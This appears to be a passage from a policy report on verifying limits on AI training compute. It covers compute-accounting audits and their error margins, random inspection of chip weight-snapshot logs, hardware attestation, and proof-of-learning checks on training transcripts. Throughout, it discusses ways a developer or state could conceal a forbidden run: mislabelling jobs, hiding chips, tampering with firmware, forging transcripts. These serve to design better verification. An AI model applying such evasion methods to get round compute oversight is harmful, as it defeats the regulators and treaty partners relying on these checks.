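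In a sample entry, a training script used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the speed Meta achieved on H100s, that many hours would amount to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 70 times as many hours, so it should stand out if the company records it as a single job. If the company records it as many smaller jobs, an auditor needs the links between entries to see that they belong to one run.

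The company then adds up the hours, converting different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the work into categories. In an example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research that improves AI capabilities, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer traffic that the company also trains on, 4% to systems that detect misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing this breakdown every two weeks, along with the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate.

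These percentages alone do not show whether the company has stayed below a compute threshold. If it had 500,000 H100s, 64% of their capacity over 90 days would be about 10²⁷ FLOP. The company could have used that compute for hundreds of permitted experiments or for one run at 100 times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the published breakdown would be the same in either case. The Verifier needs the underlying entries, or an auditor who has examined them and can state the size of the largest run.

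### Sampling the entries

An auditor cannot read every entry, so Dean and Larsen propose describing a random sample of the research projects the company has classified as not improving capabilities. They suggest sampling about 30 projects per disclosure, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

This method is likely to select large projects. In the example, the company devotes 4% of its compute to this kind of research, which for 500,000 H100s is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. A mislabelled run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 16% of that compute. If it ran at a steady rate, a single sample of 30 would include it more than 99% of the time, assuming independent draws. A project that used only 1% of the category's compute would appear in about one sample in four.

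Even if the project is selected, the auditor may not recognise it as training. The auditor needs an accurate description and enough access to check it against the code and data. The sample also covers only one category. For work that the company has recorded as serving customers, an auditor could compare the number of tokens with the GPU-hours. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a million tokens. If the GPU-hours are far higher than the tokens would require, the chips may have done something else. But chips are often much less efficient at generating text than at training, so this comparison would need a wide margin.

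In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define categories that still work if companies reframe their work to avoid a limit. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they accept that small workloads hardly matter. A Verifier of non-training could similarly count uncertain work as training. If it counted all work as training, which would be the simplest rule, any company with more than a few thousand H100s would appear to exceed a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

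### Closing the books

To confirm that the entries are complete, the auditor compares them with the chip inventory. For each period:

number of chips × hours in the period = recorded GPU-hours + idle GPU-hours + unexplained GPU-hours

A company with 500,000 H100s has 168 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. Suppose its database records 152 million GPU-hours of work, and it can show that its chips were idle for another 12 million. The remaining 4 million are unexplained. At Meta's speed, they would be enough for 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the compute needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, even though the company has explained nearly 98% of its GPU-hours.

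The developer also needs evidence for the time it reports as idle. Dean and Larsen's idle category covers downtime, newly installed equipment and spare chips kept ready for failures, and they ask companies to estimate the total. Their example figure of 7% is reasonable for a business report, but with 500,000 H100s it represents about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. If the company records all unexplained capacity as idle, the totals will always match, so comparing them will establish nothing.

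Detailed records are difficult to keep for very large clusters. Erben and colleagues report that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They recommend that regulators consider accepting averages for chip use and utilisation instead of a log for every chip. Averages would be enough to estimate the size of a declared run, but they could conceal several percent of unexplained time.

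The inventory must be complete, but the company's database cannot establish that. Chips missing from the inventory add nothing to either side of the equation, so finding them requires a different kind of search.

### What the 6% error measures

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to mislead the auditors. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. This figure is an estimate, not a measured result.

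The disclosures divide up a company's total compute, so the 6% error probably means that up to 6% of the total could be in the wrong category or missing from the account. It does not mean that auditors would catch 94% of violations, or that a disclosure has a 6% chance of being false. A company could misreport 5% of its compute in every period and stay within the error.

An error of this size may be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's own purpose, which is to get companies to move compute away from capabilities research. In the first example, that research takes 66% of compute once they include the customer traffic used for training. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap of 15%. If a company reported 15% but another 6% of its compute was misreported capabilities research, the true share would be 21%, still less than a third of the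 original 66%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by a year.

Lifland also prefers limits on research compute to limits on training runs alone. If companies delay large runs but continue to improve their methods, he expects unused progress to build up, which could cause a sudden jump when the runs resume. Under his approach, an auditor has to verify a share of total compute, whereas a compute threshold requires the auditor to rule out any run above a fixed size.

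### The largest run that fits inside the error

The largest run that an audit's error could hide is:

error share × number of chips × useful speed per chip × time

For a company with 500,000 H100s, a 6% error is equivalent to 30,000 chips. At the useful speed Meta achieved, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, those chips could do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is about nine times a threshold of 10²⁵ and more than twice what Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. An audit with this error could not support a claim that the company stayed below the threshold.

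The table gives the same calculation for companies of different sizes. The last column shows how small the error must be to leave no room for a 10²⁵ run.

| H100s | Largest run within a 6% error over 90 days (FLOP) | Error needed to rule out 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | below 32% |
| 50,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | below 6.4% |
| 500,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | below 0.64% |
| 2,000,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | below 0.16% |

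A 6% error is small enough for a company with up to about 54,000 H100s, but the largest developers would need an audit at least ten times as accurate. The result also depends on the threshold. The company with 500,000 H100s would just pass at 10²⁶, with no margin for chips outside the inventory, and would pass easily at 10²⁷.

The error would still be too large for the lower threshold if the 6% referred only to reported capabilities research rather than to all compute. For a company that keeps to the 15% cap, the error would be 0.9% of its total compute, or 4,500 of the 500,000 chips. Those chips could still perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

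More frequent reports do not help by themselves either. In two weeks, the 30,000 chips could do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is already above the threshold. Even with daily reports, a training run could continue from one report to the next, so the Verifier would have to add up the errors over the whole period of the claim.

The calculation assumes that a company could use all of the error for a single run. This makes the figure too high for most companies, because some of the error would be honest mistakes spread across many sites and hours, and training works best on chips with fast connections to each other. But Meta's speed is below the maximum, and at the H100's 16-bit peak the same 30,000 chips could do 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is a fair starting point because a verifier has to plan for a company that is trying to hide a run.

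Financial accounts can also be too coarse to reveal a training run. Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $7 million, less than 0.1% of the half-year total, and would not be visible in figures like these.

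### Objections to the audits

Producing the accounts would take work, because companies would have to record jobs on many kinds of chips and sort them into categories that their engineers may not use. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But much of the basic information already exists, since developers need it to manage their spending and cloud companies need it for billing. Sampling also limits how many projects the auditors must examine in detail. The work therefore seems manageable for an audit with a 6% error. Reducing the error to 0.6% would require evidence about far smaller amounts of chip time and could cost much more.

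Companies may also object that the records would reveal trade secrets. The database contains code, datasets and customers' conversations, and rivals could learn something about a company's strategy even from the published totals. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not strictly necessary, so the auditor could see the details and publish only a conclusion. Erben and colleagues add that hardware figures are usually less sensitive than a model's design or training data. Fist, Khan and colleagues defend wider disclosure about AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, arguing that leading companies probably already understand most industry-level technical figures. However, they would share some information only with the government, and they oppose requiring disclosure of the technical information by law.

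Companies that coordinate their limits could also face problems under competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US courts could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the firm recommends government involvement and possibly new legislation. This concern applies mainly to agreements between companies to slow down. A government that required audits would avoid much of it.

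The most serious objection is that the company writes the logs. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, that staff could hide work from their leadership, and that a company could satisfy the reporting rules while defeating their purpose. They particularly worry about computing outside the company's systems and about capabilities research recorded as something else. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

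Dean and Larsen also want false disclosures to carry legal consequences. Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Later, the reports would become part of financial disclosures or fall under a regulation with stronger penalties. Dean and Larsen expect this to encourage internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something false. Present penalties differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, while a fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

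Outsiders with regular access could make false logs harder to maintain. Holland & Knight describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could talk to engineers and check whether projects match their descriptions. But they would still rely on the company's systems to learn what its chips were doing.

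AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits as early as is feasible. Legal penalties and resident evaluators offer less reassurance between states, because a foreign government may not trust an auditor, a court or a company that answers to its rival. That government would need some way to compare the logs with evidence from the chips.

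## Evidence from random inspection of chips

A government that does not trust its rival's logs could look for evidence on the chips themselves. It could not examine hundreds of thousands of chips, but a large training run uses so many that a random sample will probably include some of them. In Shavit's 2023 design, each chip stores a small record of its own activity, and inspectors examine a random sample large enough that it will probably include at least one chip used in a forbidden run. Nobody has built the system, and all of its numbers are calculated from assumed values.

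### From the chip to the inspector

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so the training software splits the weights across many chips and updates them after every training step. At any moment, each chip in the run holds a current piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of this piece, called a weight snapshot. The Prover stores the snapshot, and the firmware computes its hash, a short code that in practice only this exact data could produce. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it lets the Verifier confirm later that the Prover has handed over the original snapshot.

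The firmware can write the hash to a part of the chip's memory that no other software can change, which suits data centres without an internet connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with a secret key, send it to a server the Verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work. The snapshots have to come at random moments because a Prover who knew the schedule could prepare for them.

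The Prover also keeps a training transcript for every run, which contains the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints needed to re-run parts of it. Even small runs need transcripts, since a snapshot from one chip does not show how large the whole run was. The Prover regularly reports hashes of its snapshots and of the transcripts they belong to.

The Verifier then draws chips at random from a register of all the chips the Prover owns. Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which may suit a Prover who does not want inspectors in the building. For each chip, the inspectors:

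1. compare its serial number with the one the Verifier drew, to confirm that the Prover still has that chip;
2. read the hashes in its log;
3. look for physical signs that somebody has tampered with the logging.

Every hash must match a run the Prover has declared. The parties would separately use a trusted cluster to check whether the transcript of that run produces the snapshot.

### Why one chip is enough

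Suppose a forbidden run used 40,000 chips and the sample includes one of them. Its log contains the hash of a model that had already received more than the permitted compute. If the Prover supplies the true transcript, it shows the size of the run, and if the Prover supplies a false one, the test on the trusted cluster should expose it. Altering the log should have left marks on the chip, and a Prover that cannot produce the chip has to explain where it went. Since the Verifier needs to find evidence on only one chip, the Prover has to hide it on all 40,000.

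Some of these outcomes are stronger evidence of a violation than others. A snapshot with an authentic transcript of an oversized run leaves little to investigate, whereas a hash with no transcript may be an honest mistake and would call for an investigation.

### The sampling formula

Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

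Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The last column of the table gives values for a present-day example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP somewhere among one million H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | 62 (the result) |
| p | Required chance of drawing at least one incriminating chip | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run to detect, in FLOP | 10²⁶ |
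| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Number of chips in the register | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

One H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its 16-bit peak, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days therefore needs at least H / (aT), or about 38,600 chips, which is 3.86% of the million.

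A chip from the run incriminates the Prover only if it took a snapshot during the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 3.67% chance of being incriminating.

The chance that s chips all miss the run is 0.9633 to the power of s. This falls to 10% at about 62 chips, so the Verifier must inspect 62 chips a month, or 750 a year. That is less than one chip in a thousand. The final factor, Tm / T, equals one in this example but matters for longer runs, which the Verifier can sample in several monitoring periods.

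A forbidden run would have had a 90% chance of showing up in the sample. A clean sample does not make the Verifier 90% certain that the Prover complied, because that certainty also depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. For example, a Verifier who started with a 20% estimate would lower it to about 2.4% after a clean month. For a 99% chance of detection, the Verifier would have to inspect 124 chips a month, twice as many as for 90%.

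The number of chips the Verifier must inspect also depends on how efficiently the Prover uses its chips. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1, the run would need about 96,000 chips, and inspecting 24 a month would be enough. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the run would need only about 19,300, and the Verifier would have to inspect about 124 a month.

### From a single developer to the whole world

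Shavit applies the formula to past models and to projections of larger ones, again with 90% detection and one snapshot every ten days. The table gives some of his results.

| Run to detect | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google's 2022 language model) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
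| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures match the formula for a run that lasts a full year. If the Prover completed the largest run in 30 days, it would need about half of the 100,000 chips at once, and roughly 45 inspections a year would be enough instead of 60.

The number of inspections needed to detect a training run is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. Detecting a run the size of PaLM's would require inspecting about 3% of the stock each year, and detecting one the size of GPT-3's almost a quarter. A strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be expensive to check this way, and would become more so each year as chips get faster and a run of the same size needs fewer of them.

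For large developers, random chip inspection is far more precise than an audit with a 6% error. If a company has 500,000 H100s, the Verifier would need about 313 inspections a month to have a 90% chance of detecting a 30-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

If states pool their suspicions and treat all the world's chips as one stock, Shavit estimates that a staff about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectorate could carry out the inspections. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP that inspectors must detect within 30 days of its end. This requires roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can examine 1,000 chips a year. The agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

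The rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is an assumption and may depend on bringing the chips to a central place. The estimate also leaves out the staff who would check the transcripts. The stock of chips has since grown, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, a stock that size would require about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest organisation.

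### Longer runs and shorter ones

The formula assumes a certain run length, so Shavit checks whether a Prover could lower the chance of detection by choosing a different one. A run on fewer chips is less likely to be caught by any one draw, but it lasts longer and so goes through more rounds of inspection. These effects almost cancel out. In the example with a million chips, stretching the run from one month to ten reduces the chance of detection from 90% to about 89.6%. In every case Shavit examined, the reduction was below 5%, even for runs a hundred times longer.

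A shorter run on more chips is easier to detect because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips, so more chips hold at least one. If the Prover completed the run in ten days on about 116,000 chips, the same 62 inspections would have about a 99% chance of detecting it.

Taking a snapshot every day instead of every ten days would reduce the required inspections only from 62 to 59. But each snapshot pauses a chip, and chips in a training run often have to wait for one another. In a run on 38,600 chips with one snapshot per chip every ten days, some chip would pause about every 22 seconds. Assuming each pause held up the whole run for one second, the Prover would lose over 4% of its training time. Shavit recommends the lowest frequency that still leaves a snapshot on most chips, and expects Provers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

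### Runs just above the threshold

A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if it comes from after the run crossed the threshold, because the Prover could have stopped the run at any earlier point. A run that ends just above the threshold produces very few such snapshots, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, twice the threshold. In the example, 62 inspections a month give a 90% chance of detecting a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower chance of detecting runs between 10²⁶ FLOP and that size.

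The Verifier can fix this by entering half the real threshold into the formula. This raises the number of inspections to about 125 a month for the million H100s, and to 627 a month, or about 7,600 a year, for the company with 500,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight inspectors could do the latter at Shavit's assumed rate. He adds that missing a violation of less than twice the threshold may not matter much, since models improve slowly with extra compute. That is reasonable as an argument about danger, but a party that claims to have stayed below H has still broken its promise if it used 1.5H.

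Detection can also come too late. The Verifier aims to find the run within 30 days of its end, when the Prover already has a finished model that it can copy. To catch a run in progress, the Verifier would inspect chips continuously and plan the inspections to detect a smaller fraction of the threshold, which again requires more inspections.

### Chips that the sample does not cover

The Verifier can draw only from chips in the register, so this method cannot find hidden ones. (Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them.)

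Some registered chips may be exempt. AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise training. Schools and small laboratories might also need an exemption because the logging would cost them too much. Shavit accepts that, until someone finds a reliable way to tell these uses apart, the guarantee would cover only the chips the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor.

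The exempt share has to be very small. At full speed, 38,600 of the million H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and about 3,200 could do it in a year, so exempting even 0.3% of the stock would leave room for a forbidden run. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot work together on large-scale training, though inspectors would then need a way to confirm how the chips were connected. Inference is easier to include in inspections, because the firmware can take snapshots of a model in use and the Prover can show which model they came from.

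On chips that do keep logs, the firmware has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different places in memory. The Prover could disclose where its program keeps them, and the Verifier could later check this against the code. A stricter rule would allow only programs that a server trusted by the Verifier has examined and signed. Apple similarly restricts iPhones to approved apps. AI developers might find such a rule hard to accept because they constantly rewrite their code.

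For older chips without the necessary security features, Shavit suggests permanently connecting them to a host processor that has those features and can manage the logging. Replacing the chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

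### What current chips can attest

The Verifier also has to know that the firmware takes the snapshots. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with system software signed by an approved party, usually the manufacturer. If the manufacturer signs only firmware that includes logging, and the chip refuses older versions, the Prover cannot simply install firmware that doesn't log. Shavit notes that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

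A chip can report its software to an outsider through attestation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as signed evidence from hardware about its identity, configuration and operating state. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the outsider checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measured software matches a version the outsider trusts, and that the reply is not a copy of an earlier one. Passing these checks is evidence that the machine started with the trusted software.

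The H100 already has much of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists secure boot, signed attestation reports, and secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Cloud companies use these features to reassure customers that their data is safe on shared machines. The UK AI Security Institute has used a related technology, Confidential Computing, to run safety tests on a model confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

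Proof of non-training requires more, because the firmware has to stay in place for months. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to confirm this. For example, the chip could have a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, or the Verifier could request attestations at random times. They also call for secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it without leaving a trace.

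They also describe a more ambitious use of the same features. When the Prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights and data are. The system software checks the declaration and signs a certificate. Each chip keeps a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that the Prover cannot withhold any unnoticed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that sign measurements of how much computation a training run used. The Verifier could add up these measurements directly, whereas with Shavit's snapshots it can only infer the size of a run from the transcript. A limited version of the certificates exists as open-source software, but nobody has solved the problem of recognising weights and data that a Prover has deliberately disguised.

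### How secure the features are

Baker and colleagues doubt that these features are secure enough in the current generation of AI chips or the next. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features from leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were ten years ago.

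Commercial pressure partly explains the weaknesses. Extra security can slow a chip down or delay its release. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made.

Random inspection makes some of these weaknesses less serious. Shavit accepts that a Prover with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's protections, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, especially if it is in tamper-evident packaging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise recommends aiming for tamper-evident hardware, as IAEA inspectors do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

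Shavit's formula assumes that inspectors recognise every chip with altered logging, but a purely digital attack may leave no physical mark. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips, the Verifier in the example would have to inspect about 125 chips a month instead of 62. If an attack left no trace, more inspections would not help.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "medium" and estimates that development would take one to five years. It considers logging on existing chips probably still worth trying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies Shavit's logging and transcript checks as technically plausible but without a working prototype. For on-chip mechanisms that measure or enforce limits on computation, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus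 another four years until enough chips have them. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between 2032 and 2034.

Inspectors could start much sooner. The same paper rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor chips continuously. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare reflect this difference in readiness, with seven of the eight including on-site inspectors and four including checks built into the chips. Without working logs, however, an inspector who opens a server can confirm that a chip is present but cannot tell what it did last month.

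### When rivals make the chips

Attestation leaves the Verifier dependent on whoever made the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that it shifts trust to the hardware vendor, the supply chain and the people who manage the secret keys. A US regulator may accept this when inspecting a US company's Nvidia chips, but China might not trust a log produced by Nvidia's firmware, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Shavit also considers the possibility that a chipmaker and a Prover collude to build in a hidden way to turn off the logging.

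Open designs would help because experts from both sides can study them for hidden functions. Google's OpenTitan project has published a design for the part of a chip that its security depends on. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to integrate another open design, Caliptra. The experts would still need to confirm that the finished chip contains the open design and relies on it.

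Baker and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of chips to check that they match the published design. Technicians would remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by working on several copies at once or scanning only the security module. The inspection destroys the chip and requires the manufacturer to disclose valuable designs.

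The parties would also have to end the manufacturer's usual power to approve new firmware on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking its signing keys and giving the authority to a Verifier that both sides accept. They think these problems can be solved in the long run, but the work could be slow and expensive, and states might have to replace millions of chips.

Some researchers therefore try to avoid relying on the AI chips at all. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster. Such designs give a less direct view of what each chip did, but the parties can build and examine the monitoring equipment separately and add it to chips that are already in use.

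## Evidence from re-running and cryptographic proofs

The hash of a snapshot on a chip is of little use unless the Verifier can check the Prover's account of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training and require the Prover to hand over its data and model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the Prover's account by checking only a small part of the run. Nobody has yet used any of these methods on a model near the proposed thresholds.

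### Repeating parts of a run

Jia and colleagues proposed the original method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to help developers show that they own a model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, at regular intervals. It gives the Verifier these checkpoints, the training settings, and the data in the order the training software used it. The Verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training for each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

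The two rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences build up. The Verifier therefore measures how far apart they are in relation to how far the weights moved during the segment:

relative error = distance between repeated and reported checkpoint ÷ average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance. The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to reject false segments.

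Suppose a Prover divides a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B into 1,000 segments, and a tenth of the reported segments are false. If the Verifier repeats 44 segments at random, and repeating a false segment always exposes it, the Verifier has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The repeats take 4.4% of the original computation, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 48 days at the speed Meta achieved. With 10,000 shorter segments, 44 repeats take about five days, but the Prover has to store ten times as many checkpoints. One copy of the weights fills 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the total grows from 0.8 to 8 petabytes, or more if each checkpoint includes the running averages that most training software keeps for every weight.

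Once the Verifier trusts the transcript, it can calculate the training compute with the usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens). However, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that forged transcripts have passed the original version of the check.

### Proof of training transcript

Proof-of-learning assumes that a cheat wants to save effort, since a false claim of ownership is hardly worth more than the cost of training the model. A Prover that hides a forbidden run trained the model itself, so it has the true transcript. It may also be willing to spend more on hiding the run than the run itself cost, for example twice as much.

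In 2023, Shavit therefore set a stricter goal called proof of training transcript. The Verifier must be able to tell that a transcript is the original one behind a snapshot, or very close to it. In Shavit's terms, a protocol is J-efficient if checking takes at most time J, and F-hard if nobody can produce a substantially different transcript that passes in less than time F. A useful protocol has a small J and an F so large that forgery is impractical. Shavit left finding such a protocol to later research but suggested several precautions.

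The Prover would have to generate the initial weights, which are normally random numbers, from a short seed with a publicly known program. The Verifier could then regenerate them and confirm that the run started from an untrained model. This check is particularly useful for a compute threshold because it prevents the Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones.

The Prover would also commit to the settings and data by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them before training starts. At that point nobody knows what the weights will be when the firmware later takes a snapshot, so the Prover cannot choose false data to match them. It isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training.

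The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will run. Even if no single test is provably secure, not knowing the tests may deter a Prover that can't risk being caught.

### The trusted cluster

In Shavit's design, both sides agree on a trusted cluster to keep the Prover's data and weights confidential. The cluster is a small set of chips with no outside connections and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together.

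The Verifier chooses which segments to test based on the reported hashes and perhaps a few basic figures, such as the distance between successive checkpoints. The Prover then loads the actual data, settings and checkpoints into the trusted cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, and compares the result with the snapshot from the inspected chip. It reports only whether the Prover passed or failed, and a failure leads to an investigation. The cluster can also check the transcript against the agreed rules, for example by adding up the compute.

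In the earlier example, inspectors examine 62 of a million H100s each month. With a snapshot every ten days, each chip holds about three, so the cluster would have to match around 186 snapshots a month to transcripts. Many of these snapshots may come from the same few runs, which would reduce the work.

For this to work, the Verifier has to trust the cluster's results, and the Prover has to trust that nothing leaks out of it. Different types of chips also round numbers differently, so the parties may need a separate cluster for each type. Shavit expects these clusters to be quite challenging to maintain.

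### Testing what data a model learned from

Choi and colleagues tested some of these ideas in experiments. Their goal, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data, was for a developer to be able to convince a Verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. The Verifier could then work out the amount of computation from the size of the dataset. The researchers wanted tests that took little enough computation to run on every segment, so that the Verifier would only have to repeat the training for segments that looked suspicious.

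Their main test relies on short-term memorisation. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text of the same kind, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measured it as follows:

memorisation of a passage = average prediction error on unused text − prediction error on the passage

In an honest transcript, memorisation of each segment's data peaks at the checkpoint right after that segment. If the Prover invents a checkpoint or joins checkpoints from two different runs, this pattern breaks. The Verifier can detect the break using 1% of the data.

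The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the Prover left out. Missing passages would behave like unused ones, so memorisation of about half of them would increase over a segment by less than the median for unused passages. If only 10% of the claimed passages fall below that median, at most about 20% can be missing. Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and the test consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training.

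A limit on training compute gives Provers the opposite incentive, to train on more data than they report. Memorisation tests cannot reveal this, because the Verifier doesn't have the extra data to test. Choi and colleagues looked at how far the weights moved. When they added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more text from a different source (code from GitHub), the weights moved noticeably further than in the neighbouring segments, and repeating the segment confirmed the difference. They acknowledge that smaller additions can escape detection. Such additions matter most when the reported run is close to the threshold, whereas a run declared at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need twice the reported training to reach 10²⁵.

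In a later version of Shavit's idea of a fixed starting point, the developer hashes the whole dataset to produce a seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the weights and the order, so the developer cannot adjust the dataset later to fit a finished model.

The experiments were small. Choi and colleagues mainly tested a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the usual formula, the training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to one billion parameters. Memorisation was clearer in the larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

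They calculate that the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, this would be 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 38 days on a trusted cluster of 100 H100s at the speed Meta achieved. The tests do not cover reinforcement learning. The developer also has to disclose its data, weights and code, although they suggest that a secure cluster could keep this material confidential.

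### Getting the same result twice

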